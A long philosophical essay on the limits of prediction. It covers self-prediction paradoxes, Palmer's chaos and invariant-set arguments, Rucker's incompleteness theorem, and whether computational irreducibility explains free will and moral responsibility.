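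Ismael thinks this is more than a lack of information. In relativity, two events have no objective order in time if no signal could pass between them. So she holds that there is no fact, from the forecaster's position, about whether the distant pulse has already set out. On this view, the complete state of the world at an earlier time is not fixed in advance for anyone inside it. She therefore separates two doctrines that people often confuse. In these theories, it is true that the state of the whole world at a time fixes everything later, but false that every event is the necessary result of things in its own past.

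Dorst objects in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that the oracle does not need to know that its information is complete. It might collect many facts and guess that there are no more. If the guess is correct, the oracle has the complete state, and the puzzle returns. Dorst also imagines a world like the Game of Life with clearly marked edges, whose inhabitants could visit every cell and record its state.

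Dorst prefers an explanation that Ismael gave in 2016 and later abandoned. It relies on the view, named after David Hume, that laws of nature summarise everything that happens and do not make things happen. On this view, a forecaster with a box in its future must have been wrong about the laws, because what the box does is part of what they summarise. Dorst accepts that this works only if the future does not yet exist, which many physicists and philosophers deny. According to Dorst, *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability* (Garrett and Joaquin, 2021) argues more simply that the situation is logically impossible and needs no further explanation. Dorst compares this with the halting problem, where nobody asks what prevents the impossible program from existing.

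Dorst is right that missing data do not explain the failure. A forecaster who keeps her forecast in an envelope needs only ordinary information, such as whether the battery works and what somebody else will enter. If she has to enter her own forecast, she fails even with the same information. She fails because her forecast is one of the causes of the event, as Ismael also says in the last part of her paper.

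This also explains the lucky oracle, without any theory of laws. From the correct state and the correct laws, the oracle can work out what it will print and which light will flash. If it is programmed to print the light it predicts, its prediction switches between red and green until something stops the calculation, and the word it then prints is false. No program can print the right word, even with correct data and laws.

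### Predicting oneself

David Wolpert describes every device that observes, predicts or remembers as something that can be set up with a question and gives a yes-or-no answer. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves that for every such device, there is some question about its universe that it cannot answer correctly. One such question is "Will your answer to this question be no?" If the device answers yes, the true answer is no, and if it answers no, the true answer is yes.

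Two devices, Alice and Bob, also limit each other if we can choose their questions independently. We can ask Alice whether Bob's answer will be yes, and Bob whether Alice's answer will be no. If Alice is right, the two answers are the same, and if Bob is right, they are different, so at least one device is wrong.

Wolpert (2017) argues in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* that such limits hold even in a finite world without chaos, and for devices with more computing power than any Turing machine. They therefore do not depend on irreducibility or undecidability. He calls some of the proofs almost trivial, and Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* quotes Scott Aaronson's remark that the basic point "always seemed pretty obvious". The result does rule out a Laplacean demon that is part of the universe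 and can answer every question about it. But it relies on questions about the demon's own answers, which anyone else may be able to predict.

A physical agent can predict some of its own future states. A computer can print "I shall print 7 at noon" and then do so, and most people correctly predict that they will go to bed tonight. Takács's conclusion in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, that a physical agent cannot predict its own future states at all, is therefore too strong.

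Ismael criticises Lloyd for attributing the difficulty of self-prediction to the amount of computation it requires. Even someone who could simulate her own decision instantly could look at the result and do the opposite. This applies to people inclined to defy forecasts. For anyone else, nothing stops an accurate early result from coming true, and the computation Lloyd describes is a real obstacle. Ismael adds that some statements about oneself cannot be false. If someone asks a computer which word it is about to display, any word it displays is correct. She thinks a decision resembles such an answer, because settling what one will decide is deciding it.

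### Rucker's incompleteness theorem

Moore built the halting problem into one physical system, a particle moving among mirrors. In *An Incompleteness Theorem for the Natural World*, the mathematician Rudy Rucker (2013) extends this kind of result to most complex natural processes. He considers formal systems of science, which consist of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check. If such a system proves only true statements, then for each of these processes there are sentences about the process that the system can neither prove nor refute.

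Suppose that for every starting state, a formal system could prove either that a process will reach some target state, such as a planet escaping from its star, or that it never will. Given any starting state, a computer could then find out whether the process reaches the target by generating the system's proofs one after another until it came to the one it needed. If the question is undecidable, no algorithm can answer it for every starting state, so there must be at least one for which the system proves neither answer.

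The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends largely on two assumptions. Rucker assumes that natural processes are computations, and that most complex ones have some target state for which the question is undecidable. He calls the second assumption the Halting Problem Hypothesis and presents it as weaker than Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence. Rucker (2004), in *natural unsolvability*, had already proposed much the same idea as a more defensible form of the Principle. The hypothesis is a conjecture about nature, and it is false for any process with finitely many possible states, because such a process must eventually repeat itself.

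Rucker's undecidable sentences concern an entire endless future. One can answer a question with a deadline, such as whether the planet will escape within a million years, by simulating the process up to that deadline. The theorem therefore does not rule out a complete set of correct forecasts for next week or any other fixed period.

### What is impossible and what is only hard

An embedded predictor provably cannot:

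- enter a correct forecast into a working device that does the opposite of whatever forecast it receives
- answer correctly every yes-or-no question about the future, if the questions may concern its own answers
- determine, for every program and input on a computer with unlimited memory, whether the program will ever halt
- forecast every time-limited decider by one general method that always finishes within the deciders' own limit, when both run on the same kind of machine
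- be certain of a future event, if special relativity is correct and a signal that has not yet reached the predictor could still affect the event

It merely finds these hard, sometimes too hard to achieve in practice:

- forecasting an irreducible process that runs more slowly than its own computer, which takes complete data and a great deal of computation
- forecasting a particular person who never learns of the forecast
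- forecasting its own behaviour where it has no tendency to defy the forecast
- publishing a forecast to which people respond gradually, since it has to know how strongly they will respond
- determining whether a machine with a large but finite memory will ever halt

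## Palmer's version: a universe no part of itself can emulate

The visitor who forecast the lamps knew their whole starting state and used a computer that didn't affect them. Tim Palmer, a physicist who helped develop the ensemble weather forecast, argues that nobody who tries to forecast nature in full detail has either advantage. According to Physics World, he trained in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, before he turned to weather and climate. He has written about non-computability in quantum physics since 1995, and in a 2020 essay he proposed using it to connect quantum theory, chaos and general relativity.

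Palmer borrows Wolfram's phrase but gives it another meaning. He calls a system computationally irreducible if no subsystem can fully emulate it, meaning reproduce its behaviour in every detail. Wolfram instead compares a process with every possible method of finding its outcome.

### The Andromedan butterfly

People often say that a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil can cause a tornado in Texas. In *Superdeterminism without Conspiracy*, Palmer (2024) asks whether a butterfly in the Andromeda galaxy could do the same, and answers with a calculation he credits to the physicist Michael Berry.

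Suppose air molecules are hard spheres with a radius of 10⁻¹⁰ metres that travel about 10⁻⁷ metres between collisions, which takes about a nanosecond. A wing weighing a hundredth of a gram moves one centimetre at a distance r of 10²² metres from Earth. This changes the acceleration that its gravity gives a molecule on Earth by 2Gm·Δr/r³, where G is the gravitational constant, m the wing's mass and Δr the distance it moves. The change is about 10⁻⁸³ metres per second squared, which shifts the molecule by about 10⁻¹⁰¹ metres in a nanosecond. Dividing by the molecule's radius gives the change in the angle of its next collision, which Palmer puts at about 10⁻⁹⁰ radians.

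Each collision then multiplies the error in a molecule's direction by about a thousand. A molecule that leaves at a slightly wrong angle drifts off course by that angle times the length of its flight, and the flight is a thousand times longer than the radius of the sphere it hits. After 30 collisions, which take about 30 nanoseconds, an error of 10⁻⁹⁰ has grown to about 1, and the molecule could be going in any direction. The flap happened some two and a half million years earlier, because its gravitational effect travels at the speed of light. The position of a single electron at the edge of the visible universe matters after about 50 collisions. Palmer adds that within a couple of weeks the disturbance makes large weather patterns uncertain, including the one that might produce a tornado in Texas.

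Gravity has this effect despite its weakness because nothing can shield a molecule from it. A metal box keeps out electric fields because charges in the metal rearrange until they cancel the field inside. There is no negative mass to do the same for gravity.

Palmer's figure needs a correction, though it does not change the conclusion. The butterfly pulls two neighbouring molecules almost equally, and an equal pull on both would not change their collision. Only the difference between the pulls matters, and for molecules 10⁻⁷ metres apart it is smaller than the pull itself by a factor of about 10²⁹. At a thousandfold growth per collision, the correction delays the result by ten collisions, to about 40.

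### A computer that has to track itself

Palmer concludes that a molecule's direction after a hundred collisions is "for all practical purposes uncomputable". Electrons move about in the chips of a supercomputer used to compute it, and their gravity acts on the molecule. With the figures above, moving one electron by a millionth of a millimetre in a computer ten kilometres away makes the molecule's direction uncertain in fewer than 30 collisions. The program would therefore have to represent its own electrons, and so its own computation. Citing Wolfram, Palmer calls this a computationally irreducible system, "one that cannot be computed with a computationally simpler system".

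The obstacle is storage rather than self-reference, since a program can contain a complete description of itself. A forecast of a hundred collisions needs the first angle to about 300 decimal places. An electron's pull is so weak that the computer can use a less accurate position for each of its own electrons, but it still needs more than 200 decimal places, or over 660 bits, for each one. Chips use many electrons to store one bit, and heat keeps those electrons moving too irregularly for a short description to replace the digits. The computer would therefore need far more electrons than it has, and every extra chip would add more electrons to track.

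A simpler argument covers any world with a finite number of possible states. A part of such a world has fewer possible states than the whole, so it cannot have a different state for each state of the whole.

This argument proves that nearly every finite world is irreducible in Palmer's sense, including some that are trivial to predict. In a row of a million cells under rule 204, for example, every cell keeps its colour for ever. A device made of a thousand of these cells has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, while the row has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the device cannot emulate the whole row, even though the prediction that nothing will change is always correct.

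### Missing data or a long computation?

The butterfly calculation gives no evidence of irreducibility in Wolfram's sense. Thirty collisions take only about thirty steps to work out, so nobody needs a shortcut. The forecast fails because the system is chaotic and nobody can isolate it from its surroundings. It requires starting data accurate to 90 decimal places or more, about objects as far away as Andromeda. Each collision uses up three decimal digits of those data, much as each step of the doubling map uses up one binary digit.

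Rule 30 is hard to predict for a different reason. Its starting state, a single black cell, is known exactly, but nobody knows a shortcut for computing its distant rows. In Wolfram's view, such a process can look random without any outside disturbance. Wolfram Science applies this to human thought, suggesting that the steps of thinking follow definite rules whose irreducible computation must "intrinsically produce behavior that seems to us free of obvious laws".

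A gas could be difficult in both ways. Moore built his undecidable system from a particle bouncing off mirrors, and other researchers have designed universal computers from colliding spheres, so collisions can perform complicated computation. But nobody has shown that ordinary air performs such computation, and Palmer's argument does not depend on it.

Missing data can be harder for a predictor inside the world to overcome than a lack of computing speed. A fast computer could outrun the lamps, but speed can't supply the position of an electron in another galaxy. This limits predictions about individual molecules, but the temperature of an office and the date of an eclipse don't depend on which way one molecule is going.

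Physicists' obvious objection to the whole calculation is that ordinary quantum uncertainty makes the butterfly irrelevant. A nitrogen molecule at room temperature behaves partly like a wave about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ metres long, so its sideways position after one flight between collisions is uncertain by at least about half a billionth of a metre. That is several times the radius Palmer assumes, so one or two collisions make its direction uncertain. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, the molecule's position is not even defined to the hundred decimal places at which a distant wing would alter it.

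Palmer answers that quantum uncertainty is itself a kind of ignorance. He proposes in *Impossible Counterfactuals, Discrete Hilbert Space and Bell's Theorem* (2026) that every quantum particle has a hidden property that describes its relationship with the rest of the universe and determines the results of measurements on it. If so, quantum randomness has the same source as the uncertainty about the molecule, because both depend on a universe that nobody inside can survey. This would answer the objection, but only if his replacement for quantum mechanics is correct. In the standard theory, the uncertainty is already complete, so the butterfly adds nothing to it.

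### The invariant set postulate

The replacement rests on an idea about which states of the universe are possible. Physicists represent a system's possible states as points in a state space and its history as a path through that space. An invariant set is a set of these states such that a system in one of them has always been in the set and will never leave it.

Palmer (2021), in *Bell's Theorem, Non-Computability and Conformal Cyclic Cosmology*, starts with the easy case of a point that circles a centre at a steady rate while its distance r from the centre changes at the rate r(1 − r). The distance grows when r is less than 1 and shrinks when r is more than 1, so every path spirals towards the circle r = 1 but never reaches it. A point on the circle has always been there and always will be, so the circle is the invariant set.

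Lorenz's model of convection has a stranger one. Its state consists of three numbers, x, y and z. At every moment x changes at a rate proportional to the difference y − x, while y changes at the rate x(ρ − z) − y and z at the rate xy − βz, where ρ and β are constants. For suitable constants, almost every path settles towards a shape like a pair of wings, the Lorenz attractor. The equations pull neighbouring states apart and fold them back together, over and over, so the wings consist of infinitely many thin layers with gaps between them. The shape has no volume, and its dimension is a little over 2, which makes it a fractal. According to Palmer, in *Chaos theory and the end of physics*, mathematicians proved this only in 1999, almost 40 years after Lorenz discovered it.

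Palmer's invariant set postulate, published in 2009, is that the whole universe is a deterministic chaotic system whose state lies exactly on a fractal invariant set. Lorenz's equations can start from any state, and paths that start off the attractor only approach it. Palmer instead makes the set's geometry the basic law, so a state in one of its gaps is impossible, however much it resembles a possible one. In *Discretised Hilbert Space and Superdeterminism* (2022), he concludes that one cannot freely alter the universe's starting conditions and keep its laws, because most alterations lead into a gap. He uses the gaps mainly to explain experiments connected with Bell's theorem, which seem to rule out most deterministic accounts of quantum physics. He still treats the postulate as speculative, and in *Solving the Mysteries of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) he calls it a possible foundation for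 his current theory.

Critics call theories of this kind fine-tuned, because the invariant set has no volume and the slightest change would seem to move the universe off it. Palmer replies that what counts as slight depends on how one measures distance. He prefers the p-adic distance, under which two whole numbers are close if a high power of some prime number p divides their difference. If p is 2, the numbers 2 and 10 are 1/8 apart, because they differ by 2³, while 10 and 11 are 1 apart. The p-adic distance suits fractals, and Palmer argues that it puts every state off the invariant set far away from every state on it. His reply shows that the objection depends on a particular kind of distance, but it gives no independent reason to think the p-adic distance is the right one for the universe.

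### Why membership of a fractal is called undecidable

Palmer argues that there is no test for impossible states, citing *Complexity and Real Computation*, a 1997 book by Lenore Blum, Felipe Cucker, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale. They studied an idealised machine that stores real numbers to infinitely many digits and can add, multiply or compare two of them in one step.

Suppose such a machine halts on exactly the points of a certain set. Each halting run makes a finite number of comparisons, so the points that take the same route through the program are those that satisfy a finite number of polynomial equations and inequalities. These conditions describe points, curves, surfaces and solid regions, which all have whole-number dimensions. Because the possible routes can be listed one after another, combining the sets for all the routes never produces a fractional dimension. So no such machine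 halts on exactly the points of a set whose dimension is fractional.

The Cantor set is an example. It is what remains of the numbers from 0 to 1 after removing the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for ever. To test whether a number belongs to the set, check whether it is in the middle third. If it isn't, magnify the third that contains it to full size and check again. The number 0.4 fails immediately. But 0.3 moves to 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and back to 0.3, so it never lands in the middle third and belongs to the set. A number whose digits follow no pattern may also belong to the set, but then the test can run for ever without confirming it.

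This undecidability is milder than that of the halting problem. For fractions, the test always gives an answer, because the sequence must either land in the middle third or repeat. The difficulty arises only for numbers that contain an infinite amount of data, which nobody could write down.

A 1993 result by the computer scientist Simant Dube is much closer to the halting problem. It uses the Post correspondence problem, which concerns tiles with one word on top and another below. The problem is to decide whether tiles from a given set, with as many copies of each as needed, can be laid in a row so that the top and bottom spell the same string. For example, the tiles a/ab and ba/a, laid in that order, spell "aba" on both lines. No algorithm can decide this for every set of tiles.

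Dube turned problems like this into questions about fractals. Roughly, the top line gives the digits of a horizontal coordinate and the bottom line gives the digits of a vertical one. Each tile then shrinks the picture and moves it, and using the tiles endlessly in every possible order produces a fractal. The top and bottom lines match where the coordinates are equal, which is where the fractal meets the diagonal. So no algorithm can determine, for every such fractal and every straight line, whether they meet.

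The theorem concerns a whole family of fractals, and the question may be easy for any particular one. Palmer has described the universe's invariant set only in part, so nobody can tell whether it is one of the hard ones. He concludes that nobody can know in advance whether a hypothetical state lies on it. This would make it impossible to settle some claims about what would have happened if things had been different. It would not prevent predictions of what will happen, because the actual state always lies on the set. Palmer restricts the undecidability to hypothetical states and says that processes in space and time remain computable.

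### From uncomputable to irreducible

Palmer now prefers a universe with finitely many states, which rules out undecidability. In the 2024 paper, he assumes that the layers of the invariant set stop at some finite depth. The set is then a closed loop, so the universe eventually returns to an earlier state and repeats its history. In principle, someone could list every state on the loop and use the list to answer any question about membership. For this finite case, Palmer therefore replaces "uncomputable" with "computationally irreducible".

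The replacement needs an argument that Palmer does not give. A loop can be long without being irreducible. For example, the doubling map also loops when it starts from a fraction, but repeated squaring finds any later state without stepping through the ones in between.

Palmer's 2025 and 2026 papers quantify the claim. *Rational Quantum Mechanics* (Palmer 2025) starts with the qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. Ordinary quantum mechanics describes a qubit's state by two numbers that can take any value in a continuous range. Palmer allows only values that come from fractions with a fixed, enormous denominator L, and proposes that gravity determines L. He can then represent the qubit as a string of L binary digits.

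Palmer estimates that L is about 10¹⁰⁰ for a typical qubit in a quantum computer. He argues that nobody could check within the age of the universe whether a proposed state obeys the rule about fractions, even at one step per Planck time. A Planck time is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the scale at which physicists expect current theories of space and time to fail. The universe is roughly 10⁶¹ Planck times old, which is far too short for a check that needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Palmer adds that no simpler algorithm would be fast enough.

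Whether this is so depends on how one describes the state. Reading a string of 10¹⁰⁰ digits would take too long. But if the state comes as two exact fractions, a computer can check their denominators with a few operations on hundred-digit numbers. Palmer himself uses a shortcut, a theorem of the mathematician Ivan Niven, to show without a search that certain hypothetical states break the rule. By this theorem, if an angle is a rational number of degrees, its cosine is rational only in a few cases, such as 60 degrees.

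Measurement in the new theory is chaotic, but it also has a shortcut. The string loses its last digit at every step until only one is left, so 1010 becomes 101, then 10, then 1, and that digit is the result. The string 0010, which is close to 1010 in the 2-adic sense, ends as 0. Anyone who knew the string could read the result from its first digit without running the steps. The result is unpredictable because the order of the digits depends on the particle's hidden relationship with the rest of the universe, so the predictor lacks the data it needs, as with the butterfly.

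The new theory makes a testable prediction about quantum computers. In ordinary quantum mechanics, a general state of N qubits involves 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 2 independent numbers, but N strings contain only N × L digits. If L were 16, five qubits would have 80 digits for 62 numbers, but six would have 96 digits for 126 numbers, which is less than one digit each. Palmer estimates that current types of qubit will reach this limit at between 200 and 400 qubits, and he argues that no technology will ever raise it beyond about 1,000. Above the limit, quantum computers would lose their advantage in tasks that use all the available states, such as factoring large numbers. Isolating the machine in a deep crater on the far side of the Moon would not help, since gravity would still connect it to everything else.

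Palmer thinks the test may be possible within about five years. If quantum computers stalled at the predicted size, that would support his fractions and the role he gives to gravity, but the universe could still have a shortcut. If an error-free machine with a few thousand qubits factored a 2,048-bit number that no ordinary computer could factor, the theory would be wrong.

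## Does unpredictability make an agent free?

Most of the limits on prediction apply to lamps, boxes and air molecules as much as to people. Wolfram nevertheless thinks that one of them, computational irreducibility, explains human freedom. His argument takes up four pages of *A New Kind of Science* and a few notes, and it runs roughly like this:

1. The components of a brain follow definite laws.
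2. The behaviour of the whole brain is probably computationally irreducible.
3. So no simpler law gives the outcome.
4. People regard behaviour as free when they cannot readily predict it.
5. So human behaviour appears free, although it follows definite laws.
6. Since the processes that produce it belong to the person, it makes sense to hold the person responsible.

Wolfram strongly suspects that the second premise is true but does not claim more than that. He supports the fourth by pointing to how we describe animals. When a simple creature always gives the same response to the same stimulus, we call the response a reflex. When its behaviour becomes more complex, we soon suppose that it makes decisions, because we do not expect definite rules to produce anything unpredictable. People have looked for the source of the unpredictability in fate, the stars, chaos and quantum randomness. Wolfram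 thinks none of these is necessary, since rule 30 is unpredictable without them. He allows that outside events set off most trains of thought, but adds that memory can make the same event lead to different thoughts on different days.

### Apparent freedom

Selmer Bringsjord, a cognitive scientist, examined this argument in a chapter of Zenil's *Irreducibility and Computational Equivalence* (2013). He thinks Wolfram has explained why people believe they are free, but has given no reason to think the belief is true.

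In Bringsjord's example, Bob is a Turing machine that receives perceptions on one tape and thinks on another, taking four steps of thinking for each perception. Alice knows all his rules, but she will regard him as free if she has no formula that gives his state at any given later time. Bringsjord takes it as proved that no such formula exists, since Bob is more complex than some six-state Turing machines that nobody can predict. But if Alice knows what Bob will perceive, a program that simulates him step by step gives his state at any time, and Bringsjord's definition of a formula includes such programs. She may still lack a program that finds his state with much less work.

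With that repair, Alice is in the position Wolfram describes. But each of Bob's states determines the next, so she can always work out his next state from his present one, and nothing seems to be up to him. Bringsjord compares Bob to a puppet. A spectator who does not know the choreography cannot predict how the puppet will be standing when the next act begins, yet the puppet has no free will.

Bringsjord also claims, not quite fairly, that Wolfram never even hints that our decisions are in fact free. Wolfram mostly writes of "apparent freedom", but in the closing pages of the book, online at Wolfram Science, he concludes that humans can "in a meaningful way show free will". The objection to the argument still stands, because the argument's premises are about what observers can work out. Wolfram Science's *Historical Perspectives* places the most important philosophical consequences of the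 Principle of Computational Equivalence in the theory of knowledge.

A much older proposal has the same gap. According to Wolfram Science's *The Phenomenon of Free Will*, Augustine suggested around the year 420 that God might have infinite knowledge of the future while humans could not, which Wolfram considers a very rough analogue of his own explanation. If God knew in 1900 that Ted would go to the fridge, Ted's ignorance of this would explain why he felt undecided, but it would not give him an alternative.

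In a 2012 interview, Wolfram called irreducibility "probably the answer" to two thousand years of debate about free will and determinism. The biologist Jerry Coyne replied in *Stephen Wolfram (and I) on free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2012) that behaviour with deterministic causes is still determined, however complex it looks. Coyne's test for free will is whether a person could have chosen differently if the tape of life were rerun to the moment of decision, with every particle in the same place. An irreducible deterministic brain fails this test, as a clock does, because the same starting state always leads to the same outcome.

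Coyne admits that his test has a problem too. If quantum events in the brain are random, a rerun might end differently by chance, which he does not want to count as free will. He tried requiring that the person consciously choose differently, but a random event might also produce a decision that merely feels conscious. He ended by letting the question depend on whether quantum chance affects behaviour, so his definition counts chance as free will after all.

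### The consequence argument

Coyne's test draws on the same intuition as the consequence argument, which the philosopher Peter van Inwagen set out in detail in 1983. In a passage on Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, he remarks that the argument should occur quickly to anyone looking for a case for incompatibilism. *The Consequence Argument* describes its core idea as a "transfer of powerlessness" from the past and the laws of nature to a person's acts. Van Inwagen's formal version lets us check line by line whether irreducibility makes any difference.

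Let P be a complete description of the world at some time before there were people, L the laws of nature, and A the statement that Ted goes to the fridge. The formula □p means "p is necessarily true", and Np means "p is true, and nobody has or ever had any choice about whether it is". The argument uses two rules. Rule α is that Np follows from □p, since nobody has a choice about necessary truths. Rule β is that Nq follows from Np and N(p → q), where the arrow means "if … then".

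1. □((P and L) → A), by determinism
2. □(P → (L → A)), which is line 1 rearranged
3. N(P → (L → A)), from line 2 by rule α
4. NP, because nobody has a choice about the remote past
5. N(L → A), from lines 3 and 4 by rule β
6. NL, because nobody has a choice about the laws of nature
7. NA, from lines 5 and 6 by rule β

So nobody, including Ted, has any choice about whether he goes to the fridge. His brain matters to the argument only through line 1, which requires that the past and the laws entail his act, but not that anyone could work it out, quickly or at all. The rule and the first row of rule 30 fix the colour of its two-billionth centre cell whether or not anyone computes it. Likewise, if Ted's brain performs an irreducible computation, the past and the laws still fix the result.

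Critics of the argument usually attack rule β. In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson imagined someone who could have tossed a coin but did not. She had no choice about the coin not landing heads, because she could not have made it land heads, and the same is true of tails. But she did have a choice about it landing neither heads nor tails, since she could have tossed it. Rules α and β together imply that she had no such choice. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and repaired the argument by changing the definition of N.

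Compatibilists object more generally that Rule β is invalid. If "Ted had a choice" means that he would have stayed in his chair had he wanted to, then he had a choice about going to the fridge, even though he had none about the remote past or the laws. Whether or not this objection succeeds, it applies equally to a Ted whose behaviour follows from a simple formula. Irreducibility is not a reason to accept or reject any line of the argument.

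### Unpredictable patterns and predictable people

Unpredictability is not enough for freedom, since rule 30 is unpredictable and nobody calls it free. Wolfram comes close to saying that it is enough. He traces the apparent freedom of cellular automata and of living brains to the same source, and notes that someone watching a complicated automaton might well say that it "just decides to do this or that". But in a note about purpose, he adds that will seems to need at least some coherence and consistency of action in the short term. Our muscles twitch at random all the time, partly because of signals from the brain, and we do not normally regard this as an exercise of will.

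Wolfram finds such coherence in only some automata. He sorts them into four classes by how their patterns look. Class 3 patterns look random, while class 4 patterns contain lasting structures that move about and interact. Rule 30 belongs to class 3, so the condition excludes it. Rule 110 belongs to class 4 and is universal, but nobody calls it free either. *Computational Irreducibility and the Phenomenology of Free Will* revives the idea by proposing that human decisions are class 4 processes, and that their irreducibility underlies the feeling of having open alternatives. This may be right about the feeling, but rule 110 is also unpredictable and coherent, so it must lack something else that freedom requires.

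Rule 110 does nothing that we would explain by reasons. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, takes a criterion from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We should ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives, not whether it is unpredictable. If Ted walks to the kitchen, his thirst and his belief that there is beer in the fridge explain why. Beliefs and desires do not help to explain a black cell in rule 110.

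Unpredictability does not seem necessary for freedom either. Suppose an official has never taken a bribe, and her colleagues are almost certain she will refuse the next one. She refuses because she thinks bribery is wrong. She understands what the money is for, and nobody is forcing her. If she is not free, the reason is surely not that her colleagues can predict her choice. A commenter on Coyne's post makes a similar point with two men. One chooses between an attractive woman and a tiger that will maul him. The other has the same options, but behind two unmarked doors. The first man is far easier to predict, but it would be odd to call the second freer, since he is only guessing.

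Wolfram could reply that refusing a bribe takes the official a great deal of computation, even if her colleagues can guess the result. But he also relates the amount of free will in a decision to the amount of computation needed to reach it. By that measure, if she refuses at once, out of settled habit, she shows little free will, and a colleague who agonises for a week before taking the money shows much more.

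Wolfram's reason for linking freedom with unpredictability has a deeper problem. He argues that if we could predict behaviour, we would know that it "must be determined in a definite way, and so cannot be free". But his own first premise is that the brain follows definite laws, which already determine what it does. If being determined rules out freedom, nobody is free, and irreducibility only keeps us from noticing. If it does not, a successful prediction does not threaten freedom, and we do not need irreducibility to protect it.

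### Responsibility

Wolfram's claim about responsibility is somewhat stronger, because it does not rest only on unpredictability. According to Wolfram Science, people often assume that if definite rules govern the brain, the real causes of an act are whatever gave the person that brain and that environment. Wolfram answers that when the brain's processes are irreducible, their outcome can seem in many respects free of the underlying rules. He argues that it is then reasonable to view the processes themselves as responsible, and to hold us responsible for their effects because the processes are intrinsic to us.

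Wolfram applies this to three theories of law. The first, from the behavioural sciences, is that courts should deal with people according to the rules in their brains, perhaps by treatment. He objects that irreducibility can make it impossible to work out what behaviour given rules will produce. The second, popular in economics, is that law is a system of deterrents. Irreducibility can make it impossible to foresee what a law will do, although legislators can still estimate how many drivers a fine will slow down. The third is the moral theory that people should get what they deserve for free choices. Wolfram thinks his explanation makes this theory consistent with the brain following definite rules.

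His argument depends mostly on the word "intrinsic". The official's honesty is intrinsic to her, and she deserves credit for her refusal because of it, however easy the refusal is to predict. Digestion is also intrinsic and may be irreducible, but nobody deserves blame for it.

Wolfram also says that we hold young children, animals and the insane less responsible because their computations are less sophisticated, which makes the outcomes less free of their environment and underlying rules. This is hard to reconcile with the Principle of Computational Equivalence, under which a child's brain should be as sophisticated as an adult's, since neither is obviously simple. Someone experiencing psychosis is also no easier to predict than other people, and is often harder. Courts tend to apply a different test, such as the English rules of 1843, under which an insanity defence depends on whether the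 accused knew what he was doing, or knew that it was wrong.

### Deliberation and fate

Compatibilists can make better use of irreducibility than Wolfram did. Suppose a woman spends a month deciding whether to take a job abroad. She draws up a budget, talks to friends and changes her mind twice. In a deterministic world, the past had already settled her decision, so all this effort can seem pointless.

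That conclusion belongs to fatalism, the view that the outcome will be the same whatever one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* separates determinism by laws of nature from arguments about God's foreknowledge and from purely logical ones. Bringsjord retells the best-known logical argument, which Aristotle discussed. If there will be a sea battle tomorrow, it was already true ten thousand years ago that there would be, so the admirals' decision is not up to them. This argument does not rely on laws of nature, so irreducibility cannot affect it.

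Ancient philosophers called the inference from fate to doing nothing the idle argument. If a sick man is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, so he need not call one. The Stoic Chrysippus answered that the man may also be fated to call the doctor, and to recover because of it. Likewise, in a deterministic world, the woman would have decided differently if she had reasoned differently, so her reasoning is one of the causes of her decision.

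Rucker accepts most of Wolfram's premises but blurs this distinction. In *Free Will, Immortality, and Sylvia*, he remarks that an oak that started over with the same sun, wind and rain would grow the same branches, and that a person who relived her life would repeat every blunder. He allows no shortcuts, but writes, "Free will is an illusion. Fate is more like it." Yet in his picture the universe has to go through every step to reach the outcome, whereas under fate the outcome would be the same whatever the steps were.

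Dennett also distinguishes causing from controlling, according to Philosophics' *Physics of Free Will*. The past causes what people do but does not control them, because a controller has to watch what happens and correct it. Bringsjord argues against compatibilism that if another agent had programmed our desires, acting on them would be up to that agent and not to us. Dennett's distinction suggests a reply, because the past, unlike that agent, has no plans for us. An incompatibilist can answer that we still have no alternative, with or without a controller.

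Irreducibility seems to strengthen the compatibilist's case. Determinism alone leaves open that a formula could give the woman's decision without going through her reasoning, just as a formula for the doubling map skips its intermediate states. If her decision is irreducible, no law or summary can give it with much less work than her month of thought. Lloyd claims that decisions in general have no such shortcut.

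The gain is smaller than it looks, because her deliberation could still affect her decision even if there were a shortcut for predicting it. A machine that doubles a number a million times still reaches its result by doubling, even if a mathematician can calculate the result faster. An irreducible process can also include deliberation that has no effect on the outcome. Suppose a judge studies a file for a month, then bases the verdict on the colour of the centre cell in a distant row of rule 30. The verdict may be arbitrarily hard to compute, but nothing in the file affects it.

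The woman should worry if a method always predicts her decision correctly without using her reasons at all, for example by looking only at the weather on the last day of the month. Her reasons would then seem to make no difference, however slow the method was. This is why Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, ask what a successful prediction must contain rather than how long it must take.

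### Aaronson's physical limit

Aaronson also doubts that the difficulty of computation has much to do with free will. In a 2013 discussion of his work, he said he left free will out of his long essay on why philosophers should care about computational complexity mostly because he doesn't see how the theory illuminates it much. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, he asks instead whether physics might contain an obstacle to prediction that no computer, however fast, can overcome.

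He separates the "free" in free will from the "will". He leaves the question of whether a choice is really yours outside science, since no observation could satisfy a determined sceptic. He defines freedom as a kind of unpredictability in principle that goes beyond chance. A radium atom is not free in this sense, because physics gives exact probabilities for its decay. He calls this kind of unpredictability Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainties that nobody can assign odds to.

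Aaronson's proposal starts from the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, which rules out any device that perfectly copies an unknown quantum state. If a brain's behaviour depends on such states, nobody can copy the brain exactly and run the copy ahead of the original. But a predictor without a perfect copy might still give the right probabilities, so Aaronson also supposes that some particles carry quantum states that nothing has measured since the Big Bang, and for which nobody can give even probabilities. He calls these states freebits. A photon left over from the early universe might strike a molecule in the brain, and chaos might amplify the effect until a neuron fires that would otherwise have stayed silent.

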